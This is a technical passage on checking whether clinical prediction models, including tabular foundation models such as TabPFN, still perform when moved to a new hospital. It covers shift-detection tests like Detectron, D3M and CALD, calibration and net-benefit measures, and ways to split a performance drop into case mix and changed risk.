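Another group of methods doesn't estimate performance but tests whether A's data settle what the model should predict for B's patients. If another model can fit A's patients just as well and still give B's patients the opposite predictions, then A's data say little about them, and the model is guessing. The test by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, is called Detectron and works like this:

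1. Take a small batch of m patients from B and label each with the opposite of the model's prediction.
2. Train a new model of the same type on A's data plus this batch, giving each of B's patients a weight of 1/(m + 1). With 50 patients, reversing all 50 predictions is then worth slightly less than getting one more of A's patients right, so the new model can disagree only where A's data allow it.
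3. Repeat with up to five models, each trained to disagree on the patients whose predictions the earlier ones left unchanged. Record the share of the batch on which any of them disagrees.
4. Do the same 100 times with batches of unused patients from A. Raise an alarm if B's share exceeds the 95th percentile of A's.

A variant compares the entropy, or uncertainty, of the combined predictions instead of the share. The test assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals and needs A's training data, so either A must send its rows to B or B must send its inputs to A. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can miss harmful shifts if the original model belongs to too limited a model class. For instance, retrained versions of a logistic regression with five inputs have little room to differ in their predictions for any patient.

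*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a test that doesn't need A's data at deployment. It uses a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of fixed outputs. For a batch of patients, the analyst draws many sets of predictions from that distribution and records the largest share in any set that differs from the model's usual predictions. The analyst repeats this on batches of held-out patients from A to get reference values, and the test raises an alarm if the share for B's batch exceeds a high percentile of them. Only the model and the reference values go to hospital B. The model must be built this way from the start, so D3M can't check finished boosted trees.

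Both teams tested their methods on the UCI Heart Disease data, a small public table of patients from several hospitals, where a model's performance really does fall between hospitals. The share of shifted batches that each method detected was:

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 12% | 27% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
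| Domain classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The comparison favors D3M, because D3M ran at a 10% significance level and the other figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 patients. Detectron's advantage is largest with ten or twenty patients. An ordinary domain classifier had caught up by 50 patients, fewer than the hundreds of past records that hospital B usually has before deployment.

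The table also can't show whether a method ignores harmless shifts, because every shift in it is harmful. A test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The D3M paper includes a better check, on a model that predicts death within 14 days for patients on general medicine wards. When the model was trained on data from before 2018 and tested on each half-year afterwards, its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. When a model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied to other ages, its performance fell. All the methods detected the drop, so D3M's advantage over simpler tests in this hospital dataset was fewer false alarms, not better detection.

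### CALD, a test for tabular foundation models

Detectron trains new copies of the model, which is impractical for a tabular foundation model pretrained on millions of tables. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement) to avoid this by adjusting only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns its internal representation of a patient into a prediction. Besides the context rows, CALD uses 128 labelled patients from A, called the anchor, and a batch of 128 unlabelled patients from B.

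CALD adds up two losses. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to outcome y for a patient with inputs x, and let ŷ be the model's original prediction, "outcome" or "no outcome". For a yes/no outcome, the losses are:

anchor loss = average over the anchor of −ln q(true outcome | x)

disagreement loss = average over the batch of −ln q(opposite of ŷ | x)

The anchor loss is low when the model still predicts outcomes accurately for A's patients, and the disagreement loss is low when its predictions for the batch contradict its original ones. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% starts with a disagreement loss of −ln 0.10 = 2.3, and one with a risk of 45% starts with 0.8, so the disagreement loss pushes hardest against the model's most confident predictions. CALD takes 50 small training steps to reduce the sum of the two losses, then records the anchor loss.

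An unusually *low* final anchor loss is the warning sign. If B's patients resemble the anchor patients, pushing the model to reverse its predictions for them also spoils its predictions for the anchor, and the anchor loss stays high. If they occupy a different part of the model's internal representation, the decoder can change its mind about them without affecting the anchor, and the anchor loss falls freely. To first order, one step of size η changes the anchor loss by

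−η‖g_a‖² − η⟨g_a, g_e⟩,

where g_a and g_e are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. When the gradients conflict, their inner product is negative and the second term holds the anchor loss up.

To decide what counts as low, the team first runs the procedure K times on batches of A's own patients, resetting the decoder each time. It then runs it once on B's batch and raises an alarm if the result falls below the α-quantile of the K calibration results. With α = 0.05 and K = 50, the chance of a false alarm is at most

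α + 1/(K + 1) = 0.05 + 1/51 ≈ 7.0%.

If B's patients came from the same distribution as A's, all 51 results would be interchangeable, and B's would be equally likely to hold any of the 51 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest three would be 3/51 = 5.9%. With 200 calibration runs, the bound would be 5.5%.

The bound on false alarms applies only when the two hospitals' patients have the same distribution, which they never quite do, so it is less useful to hospital B than it seems. It does not limit false alarms caused by shifts that don't harm the model's performance.

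### How CALD performed

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 simpler methods on 14 datasets, using TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2. Seven datasets were ordinary tables, and seven were images or text converted to columns of numbers. The researchers called a shift harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the largest drop they would expect from chance in samples of 1,280. Seven shifts were harmful by this definition, and they called the other seven benign.

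Two of the tables come from hospitals. In UCI Heart, the context rows came from Cleveland and the new patients from Hungary, and accuracy fell by 15.6 points, from about 82% to 67%. In the diabetes readmission data, the context rows were emergency admissions and the new patients elective ones, and accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. A good test should flag nearly all the Hungarian batches and almost none of the elective ones. The last two columns average the published results over the seven harmful and seven benign datasets:

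| Share of batches flagged | UCI Heart (harmful) | Diabetes readmission (benign) | All harmful | All benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| Domain classifier | 100% | 100% | 89% | 91% |
| KS tests on predicted risks | 81% | 60% | 88% | 53% |
| Model's highest predicted probability | 74% | 36% | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 71% | 92% | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 71% | 100% | 95% | 43% |

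Several simple tests detected every shifted batch in UCI Heart, where CALD detected 71%. But MMD and the domain classifier also flagged every elective batch in the diabetes data, so they scored perfectly on the heart data because they always raise an alarm. CALD did little better on the diabetes data. On average, CALD with TabICL has the best balance between detection and false alarms in the table, but its advantage over the model's highest predicted probability, which needs no training, is a false alarm rate 12 points lower. That simple score did better on the two hospital tables. The UCI Heart figures between 71% and 81% are uncertain, with standard deviations of more than 30 points across ten repeats.

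CALD's mechanism was also weakest on UCI Heart. The theory requires the two gradients to conflict more on familiar patients than on shifted ones, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they did in all ten datasets except UCI Heart.

CALD's alarm on the diabetes data was false by the benchmark's definition, but a hospital that uses the predicted probabilities might have wanted it. Another foundation model in the same paper had the same two accuracies on these patients, 88.6% and 90.9%. Both models probably predicted "no readmission" for nearly everyone, which would make accuracy about equal to the share of patients who weren't readmitted. If so, the readmission rate fell from about 11.4% to 9.1%, and predicted risks that were right for emergency patients could be a quarter too high for elective ones even though accuracy improved.

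#### Learning rates chosen with known shifted data

The results in the table also overstate CALD's performance in a way the bound doesn't cover. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, differed between datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose it by checking which rate gave stable results on batches known to be shifted, which a hospital testing a new site doesn't have. The bound requires the team to fix all settings in advance.

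They therefore repeated the tests with a learning rate of 0.001 everywhere. CALD's ability to separate shifted from unshifted batches hardly changed on average, though it fell a lot on some datasets and rose a lot on another. Under four kinds of stress, such as redrawing the anchor each time, the false-alarm rate averaged 6.4% to 6.8%, close to the bound of 7.0%. In a further experiment at the same learning rate, however, CALD with TabPFN detected only 29% of the shifted batches in UCI Heart.

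That experiment tried to reduce the false alarms with a second signal, the drop in the model's confidence between A and B. At A, where outcomes are available, the team averages the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. At B, it averages the probability of whichever outcome the model thinks more likely. If the model is calibrated, the difference between the two averages is close to the loss of accuracy. The experiment used 15 datasets, because one set of images appeared in two versions:

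| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms on benign shifts | UCI Heart detected | Diabetes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% | 29% | 100% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 24% | 98% | 0% |
| Both together | 77% | 17% | 29% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues present the combination as the improvement, and it cut false alarms from 50% to 17%. But the drop in confidence on its own detected far more harmful shifts than CALD and raised half as many false alarms. They prefer CALD as the main test because it has the false-alarm bound. The ranking argument behind that bound works for any statistic, as long as the team computes it the same way for every batch, so a hospital could calibrate the drop in confidence on batches from A and get the same guarantee. The drop in confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong, and it gave a false alarm on every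 batch of the bank marketing data, a benign dataset.

Methods of this kind raise false alarms because they respond to any change in the mix of patients, including changes that don't reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy equals the average of (w(x, y) − 1) × error over A's patients, where w(x, y) is how many times as common a patient with those inputs and that outcome is at B as at A. Patients whom the model predicts correctly therefore contribute nothing to the loss. If B has twice as many young patients as A, and the model predicts all of them correctly, the extra patients add no errors, but these methods will still flag the difference in inputs.

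### Why no method can rule out a change in risk

Under covariate shift, the inputs contain enough information to estimate performance, and under label shift they often do. Under concept shift they may contain none, as the laboratory test example shows. The test is positive in 26% of patients whether hospital B is identical to A or is the concept-shift hospital from the first section. But at the concept-shift hospital, the average risk that A's model predicts is four times too high, and the model's AUROC is 0.77 instead of 0.90.

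Any method without local outcomes uses only A's labelled patients, the model and B's inputs. A's patients and the model are the same whether B is identical to A or is the concept-shift hospital, and B's inputs have the same distribution, so the method's result must have the same distribution too. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when B is identical to A will therefore raise an alarm only 5% of the time at the concept-shift hospital. An AUROC estimate that is correct for a hospital identical to A is wrong by 0.13 for the concept-shift hospital. This applies to reweighting, confidence-based methods, disagreement tests and any future method that uses only this information.

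Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier at B can be determined if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with A's data and B's inputs, leave only one possible P(Y|X) at B. Without such assumptions, estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for B.

An experiment with CALD shows the same limit in real data. Nguyen and colleagues switched the outcome labels of the new patients and left their inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points across ten datasets. On nine of them, CALD's AUROC for separating the altered batches from ordinary ones was no more than 0.03 higher than when no labels had been switched. It did better on the tenth only because the way they sampled the patients also changed the inputs slightly.

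Under simulated label shift, CALD detected the shift well on seven of ten datasets but missed it in the diabetes readmission data. Readmitted patients in that dataset look much like the others, so a change in the readmission rate hardly alters the inputs. Many clinical outcomes are hard to predict for the same reason, and even label shift in those outcomes can be hard to detect from the inputs.

Concept shift often comes with a change in the inputs, since a hospital that treats patients differently usually also admits and tests them differently. This may set off an alarm, but the alarm's strength reflects the change in the inputs, not the change in risk. Outcomes from a small number of patients are much more informative. At the concept-shift hospital, A's model predicts that 20 of 100 patients will have the outcome, and the team would probably find that about five do. If the predictions were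 right, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be far below 1 in 1,000.

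## Measuring performance with local outcomes and finding the cause

Once the outcomes of hospital B's test patients arrive, the team can measure the model's performance instead of estimating it. It should start by checking whose outcomes are missing, because some outcomes are recorded only if a clinician ordered a test. A patient with no troponin result may have had heart damage that nobody looked for. If B's clinicians test mainly the patients who worry them, the tested patients will have a higher event rate than all the patients the model will score. *Beyond the Training Distribution* examines this problem with a model trained at one eICU hospital and used at three others. The outcomes came only from tested patients, and the hospitals' patients also differed. Methods that corrected for only one of these problems could misstate the model's performance.

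### AUROC and the calibration regression

The AUROC needs a confidence interval, which the team can get by bootstrapping. To do this, it redraws the test patients with replacement 1,000 times, recomputes the AUROC each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues obtained an interval of 0.89 to 0.93 on 894 women. Smaller tests give much wider intervals. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy, tested on 100 outside patients, 25 of whom developed it. The AUROC was 0.718, against 0.708 at development, but the interval ran from 0.576 to 0.831, which is consistent with anything from a nearly useless model to a good one.

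The calibration regression was more informative on the same 100 patients. The slope was 1.13, close to the ideal of 1. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept was −1.04, so the true odds were about a third of the predicted odds (e^(−1.04) = 0.35), and a patient with a predicted risk of 50% really had a risk of about 26%. The Brier score was slightly better outside (0.207) than at development (0.215), so it did not reveal the miscalibration. But the model still did worse than a rule that gave every outside patient a risk of 25%, which would have scored 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188.

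O/E and the intercept measure the same fault on different scales. ADNEX had an O/E of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than predicted, and an intercept of 0.81, meaning the odds of cancer were 2.25 times as high as predicted. Clinicians will find the O/E easier to understand.

To draw the calibration curve, the team fits the outcome as a smooth function of predicted risk, using local regression or splines, and plots it with a confidence band against the diagonal. The older method plots one point for each tenth of the patients, and the plot changes with how the patients are grouped. ADNEX's smooth curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level.

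The team usually has to assess calibration itself. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

### Net benefit at the hospital's threshold

Neither a good AUROC nor good calibration shows that acting on the model helps patients. Net benefit comes closer, because it counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones at a price that the threshold implies:

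net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and t is the predicted risk at which clinicians would act. At ADNEX's usual threshold of 10%, each false positive costs 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 of a true positive. The model flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without:

414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44

For comparison, giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0, and giving it to all 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, has a net benefit of 0.43. ADNEX's advantage of 0.014 over the second policy is equivalent to 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 women with no extra cancer missed. The advantage is small because about half of these women had cancer, so giving everyone advanced surgery was already reasonable.

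A change in event rate can turn a useful alert into a harmful one. Suppose the alert from the running example, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, fires at a predicted risk of 20%, so that the harm of a false alarm counts for a quarter of the benefit of a true one. Its net benefit is 0.160 − 0.160/4 = 0.12 at hospital A. At B it is 0.040 − 0.190/4 = −0.0075, so B would do better with no alert, although the AUROC is the same at both hospitals.

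*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* applied the Framingham hypertension model to a Norwegian cohort. The model ranked people about as well as newly built models but overstated their risk. Its net benefit was lower than theirs at every threshold and negative at the higher ones. A simple recalibration, which left the ranking unchanged, raised its net benefit close to that of the best new model.

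Clinicians have to choose the threshold before anyone looks at the results. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common shortcut of picking the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the data, because it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, and across that range the model had a higher net benefit than both simple policies.

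### Why accuracy and expected calibration error mislead

Accuracy can't detect the harm in the example above, because the alert is 80% accurate at both hospitals. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is appropriate only when the decision threshold is at or near 50%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the test patients, its probabilities improved but its accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse.

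Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |average predicted risk in group k − observed frequency in group k|

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the event rate. A model that predicts twice each patient's true risk has an ECE of 20 percentage points at hospital A, where the event rate is 20%, and 5 points at hospital B, where the event rate is 5%.

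ECE also depends on the number of patients. Chance gaps above and below the diagonal don't cancel, because ECE uses their absolute values. The table shows the average ECE of a *perfectly* calibrated model, in percentage points, with ten equal groups whose true risks are all close to the event rate:

| Test patients | Event rate 20% | Event rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
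| 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If a team compared 20,000 patients at A with 200 at B, calibration would appear five times worse at B even if nothing were wrong at either hospital. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this sensitivity to sample size among ECE's faults. Changing the number of groups doesn't solve the problem because fewer groups can hide local errors and more groups make the result noisier, especially for rare outcomes, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026).

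The integrated calibration index replaces the groups with a smooth curve but has the same bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives an example in which the true error at one risk level is 1 percentage point and the average estimate is 2.5. Where the true error is 4.5 points, the average estimate is 4.7, so the bias is worst for well-calibrated models. The paper proposes shrinking the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken curve plus noise would on average produce the observed error. In simulations this removed the most bias, though it could add a little error when there was little bias to remove.

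### Calibration tests

Three tests turn calibration into a p-value:

| Test | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | Whether observed and expected events agree across ten risk groups | The direction and location of the error |
| Cox | Whether the calibration regression has a = 0 and b = 1 | Curved errors, such as risks too high in the middle and too low at both ends |
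| GiViTI calibration belt | Whether a flexible calibration curve leaves the diagonal, and at which risks | Narrow local errors, and most errors in small samples |

The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic sums (O − E)² / (E × (1 − E/n)) over the groups, where O and E are the observed and expected events in a group of n patients. The GiViTI belt, named after an Italian network of intensive care units, starts from Cox's regression and adds the square, cube and higher powers of logit(predicted risk) as long as each new term clearly improves the fit. It then draws a confidence band around the curve.

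Finazzi, Poole and colleagues (2011), in *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes*, compare the tests on two groups of patients. In one unit with 194 patients, 32% died and the model predicted 33%, for an O/E of 0.96. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test strongly rejected good calibration (p ≈ 0.0003), and the Cox test barely rejected it (p = 0.048). The belt showed that the problem was in patients with a predicted risk above 83%, who died less often than expected.

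The other group had 2,644 patients from 103 units and an O/E of 0.83. Its calibration belt needed a curved term. Predictions were correct for risks up to about 25% and too high above that, so multiplying every risk by 0.83 would have made the correct predictions too low.

The p-values from calibration tests depend on the number of patients, as they do for tests that compare inputs. With 100,000 patients, a Hosmer-Lemeshow test will usually reject a model that predicts a 5.0% risk when the true risk is 5.3%. The calibration curve and its confidence band are a better basis for a decision, whether the model is a tabular foundation model or a logistic regression.

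None of these tests detects errors that cancel among patients with the same predicted risk. If a model overstates men's risk and understates women's by the same amount, the calibration curve for the whole hospital can lie on the diagonal. The team therefore repeats the main measurements in subgroups that it named beforehand. It should compare the subgroups' curves and intervals rather than their ECE, because the bias in ECE makes small groups look worse calibrated than large ones. A lower AUROC in a subgroup may mean only that its patients are more alike.

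### Are the patients different, or is the model wrong?

Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.82 at hospital A and 0.74 at hospital B. Hospital B's patients may be harder to rank by risk, or the inputs may predict the outcome differently there. These causes require different responses.

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend measuring how alike the two groups of patients are and reading the model's performance in that light. They use a membership model, which needs the outcomes, and also compare the mean and standard deviation of logit(predicted risk) in the two groups. A wider spread makes patients easier to rank, and a lower mean implies fewer events. These are only two numbers, so developers could publish them and B wouldn't need A's rows. The paper's example is a model for deep vein thrombosis (DVT),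 a clot in a leg vein:

| | Development | Primary care 1 | Primary care 2 | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| With DVT | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUROC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of DVT model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

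The first primary care group was almost indistinguishable from the development patients, so Debray and colleagues expected similar performance. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but the true odds of DVT were only 0.59 times the predicted odds. In hospital care, the AUROC rose by 0.06, but the model understated the odds by almost half. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors for these patients.

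#### The case-mix-corrected AUROC

The case-mix-corrected AUROC is the value that the model would reach on B's patients if its predicted risks were right. One way to compute it is to simulate an outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, at least 100 times, and average the resulting AUROCs. van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, derived a version that needs no simulation. With p_i as the predicted risk of patient i, it is

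Σ p_i(1 − p_j) over pairs with p_i > p_j, divided by Σ p_i(1 − p_j) over all pairs,

where tied pairs count half in the numerator. This is the confidence-based estimate from the previous section with a new use, since the team can now compare it with the observed AUROC. A gap between the two points to the model's coefficients.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, applied it to a model of death within six months of a brain injury. The model had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. Three of its 14 external tests show how differently similar numbers can arise:

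| Study | Observed AUROC | Case-mix-corrected AUROC | AUROC after refitting on the study's own patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model ranked patients about equally well in SLIN and SAP. The patients in SLIN were more alike, and refitting the model there did not improve its discrimination. The patients in SAP were more varied, so a correct model should have discriminated better there than it did at development, and refitting improved discrimination by 0.05. In APOE, the same three predictors were much more strongly related to death than the model's coefficients implied.

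An unchanged AUROC can hide a fault in the model in the same way. In a simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, the validation patients were more varied but the predictor's effect was weaker. The AUROC was 0.92 in both settings, but the case-mix-corrected value was 0.96.

The correction assumes the predicted risks are well calibrated. An overfitted model predicts risks that are too extreme, so its corrected AUROC is too high and the gap can be mistaken for a difference between hospitals. Computing the same gap on held-out patients at hospital A guards against this mistake.

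#### Reweighting A's patients

Reweighting splits the drop directly. The team takes held-out patients from A and weights them by the density ratio, as in the previous section. Suppose the weighted AUROC is 0.77:

| Patients | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | |
| A, reweighted to resemble B | 0.77 | −0.05 from case mix |
| B | 0.74 | −0.03 from a changed relation between inputs and outcome |

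The 0.05 drop arises because B's patients are harder to rank with these inputs, and it doesn't mean that anything is broken. Recalibration can't change the ranking, but extra inputs might improve it. The 0.03 drop is a reason to check how B defines the outcome, how it treats these patients and whether it records the inputs in the same way. Refitting the model on some of B's patients and testing it on others shows how much of the 0.03 the team could recover. If the refitted model also reaches only 0.74, the inputs are probably less predictive at B.

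*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) tested this kind of weighting on eight DVT models in 12 datasets. The weighting reduced the differences in AUROC between datasets, so case mix explained part of those differences. In simulations, it gave unbiased results only when the membership model allowed for non-linear effects and the two groups of patients overlapped.

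The split also depends on starting with the inputs. In the label-shift version of the running example, the AUROC is 0.90 at both hospitals but 0.88 on A's reweighted patients. The method would report a loss of 0.02 from case mix and a gain of 0.02 from a changed relation between inputs and outcome, even though the hospitals differ only in how often the outcome occurs.

#### A decomposition with a shared population

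In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid very large weights by comparing the hospitals on a shared population of the kinds of patient that both see often. If the samples are the same size, each patient from A gets the weight c(x), the domain classifier's probability that the patient came from B, and each patient from B gets 1 − c(x). A patient from A with c(x) = 0.99 would have a density ratio of 99 but gets a weight of 0.99 here.

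The loss is any error that the team can average over patients, such as the Brier score or the error rate. Its increase from A to B has three parts:

| Part of the increase | What a large value suggests | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at A on shared patients − loss at A on all its patients | B has more of the patients who were already hard at A | Refit on A's data with more weight on those patients |
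| Loss at B on shared patients − loss at A on shared patients | Similar patients have different risks | Find a missing variable or collect outcomes at B |
| Loss at B on all its patients − loss at B on shared patients | The model fails on patients whom A rarely saw | Collect data on those patients |

Cai and colleagues checked the method on census data, where they knew the cause of the drop. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The middle part, the change in how the predictors relate to employment, accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, and the other two parts for 0.8 and 1.4. The model had left out education, which differs between the states, and adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training data from there. When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and used it on all ages, the last part,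 which covers people rare or absent in the training data, accounted for 17.2 points, nearly the whole drop.

This method can't split the AUROC directly, because the AUROC compares pairs of patients. The AUROC and the error rate can also move in opposite directions. In the covariate-shift version of the running example, the AUROC worsens from 0.90 to 0.73, while the error rate, with an alert for every positive test, improves from 10% to 3.7% because B has so many low-risk patients.

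An average can also hide a large drop in performance in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tests whether performance drops by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size. It tests separately for drops due to a change in inputs and drops due to a change in risk. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests each variable, or small set of variables, as an explanation and keeps those that the data don't rule out. With few patients, the data rule out few explanations, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small.

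### Overlap and sample size

If hospital A had no patients over 85, the team cannot tell whether the risk for such patients differs between the hospitals, because A has no outcomes for them. The last part of Cai and colleagues' breakdown includes these patients, so it combines the effect of their being unfamiliar to the model with any change in their risk. An uncorrected unit error also removes the overlap between the hospitals' data, so the team has to fix the data mapping first.

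Splitting the drop in AUROC into its two parts also takes far more patients than measuring the AUROC itself. With 2,000 patients and 100 events at B, an AUROC of 0.74 has a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.79. That excludes A's 0.82, so the drop is real, but it includes 0.77, so the 0.03 could be chance. Excluding 0.77 would take about 5,500 patients even if that figure were exact, and it isn't, because it comes from weighted patients and an estimated classifier. The team should bootstrap the whole procedure, including the classifier, and report intervals for both the 0.05 and the 0.03.

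Hospitals in a group can measure a model's local performance more accurately by analysing their data together. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, simulated 40 hospitals with 200 patients each. The ordinary AUROC typically differed from a hospital's true value by 0.047. The researchers estimated each hospital's calibration intercept and slope in one joint regression, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and computed the case-mix-corrected AUROC from the recalibrated risks. This cut the typical error to 0.028. The joint regression needs roughly ten hospitals, so B can't use it alone.

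At a single hospital, the calibration intercept often shows a change in risk sooner than the AUROC does. In the first DVT validation, with 791 patients, the intercept of −0.52 was almost five standard errors from zero, while the AUROC had fallen by only 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02.

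## How tabular foundation models treat patients unlike their context

The same measurements apply to every kind of model, but the reasons performance drops depend partly on how the model uses data from hospital A's patients. Logistic regression and boosted trees keep only a summary of that data, as coefficients or splits. A tabular foundation model keeps the patients' records as context rows and compares each new patient with them. Its performance on a patient who resembles none of them depends on how the developers pretrained the network.

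### How the network learns to predict

TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra are prior-data fitted networks. The "prior" is a probability distribution over the ways in which a table of data could arise, and the developers choose it in advance. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain the method for statisticians, using the second version of TabPFN. Pretraining repeats four steps:

1. Draw a generator at random from the prior. The generator is a graph of variables, each computed from the variables that point to it plus random noise. The functions that link them are small neural networks or decision trees.
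2. Run the generator to produce a table. One variable serves as the outcome and some of the others as columns.
3. Split the rows into context rows, which include the outcome, and query rows, which omit it.
4. Let the network predict the missing outcomes, and adjust its weights to reduce the average of −ln(probability given to the true outcome).

Pretraining the second version used about 130 million such tables, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. A's labelled patients become the context rows D, a new patient's inputs x become a query row, and the network returns a risk in one pass.

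The penalty in step 4 is smallest on average when the network's output equals the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each θ is one possible generator. The formula averages the predictions of all generators and gives more weight to those that fit the context rows well. Suppose the prior contained only two equally likely generators. Under the first, a patient with a positive test has a 70% risk of the outcome, and under the second, 30%. Three context patients test positive, and two of them have the outcome. The probability of that result is proportional to 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 under the first generator and 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 under the second, so the first now has a 70% chance of being right. The predicted risk for the next positive patient is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%.

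The network only approximates this integral, whose value depends on the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about TabPFN's uncertainty estimates, which depend on the synthetic tables its developers designed. If the prior can't generate data resembling a hospital's, the theory gives no reason to trust the predicted risks.

Current models include TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, as well as three that appeared in summer 2026 (Google's TabFM, EXAONE-Tabular and TabDPT-Turbo). The models differ in architecture, speed and prior.

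In step 3, the context and query rows come from the same generator. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a standard network therefore never trains on queries that differ systematically from its context, as they do at hospital B. TabPFN-3.5 is a partial exception because Prior Labs changed its prior to include tables whose query rows belong to a different group from the context rows. Prior Labs' report doesn't describe how the groups differ or how many tables are like this.

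### What happens to an unfamiliar patient

According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the last step of that model is a weighted average of the context patients' outcomes:

predicted risk = Σ αₙ × yₙ

Here yₙ is 1 if context patient n had the outcome and 0 otherwise. The weights αₙ sum to 1 and are larger for context patients whose internal representation resembles the new patient's. The model repeats this with several sets of weights and several versions of the table, then combines the results. TabPFN-3.5 also computes its prediction from the context outcomes this way.

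The network compares each query row with the context rows, not with other query rows. A patient at B therefore gets the same predicted risk regardless of who else B admits, and the network can't adjust for B's lower event rate. Under the pure label shift of the running example, with A's patients as context, the true odds at B would be 0.21 times the predicted odds, just as for a well-calibrated logistic regression fitted to A's patients. Pretraining on millions of tables can't correct this, because A's patients and one row from B contain no information about how common the outcome is at B.

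Covariate shift is easier to handle. The integral depends on the risk for a patient with inputs x but not on how common such patients are at B, so a correct prediction at A is also correct at B. The network only needs enough similar patients among its context rows. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one input between 0 and 1 and a continuous outcome. Five sixths of the training values were in the lower half of the range, and five sixths of the test values were in the upper half. They gave TabPFN 500 to 1,200 training rows and made no correction for the shift. In four of five simulated relationships, TabPFN had a lower error than a recent method designed for covariate shift, and with 800 rows or more it matched or beat a version of that method that had access to the true averages.

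This is good evidence that a pure shift in patient mix need not hurt a tabular foundation model, but the test was mild. Even with 500 rows, about 83 lay in the upper half, which is plenty for one input. A hospital table has dozens of inputs, and patients who are rare at A may be rare because of a particular combination of inputs.

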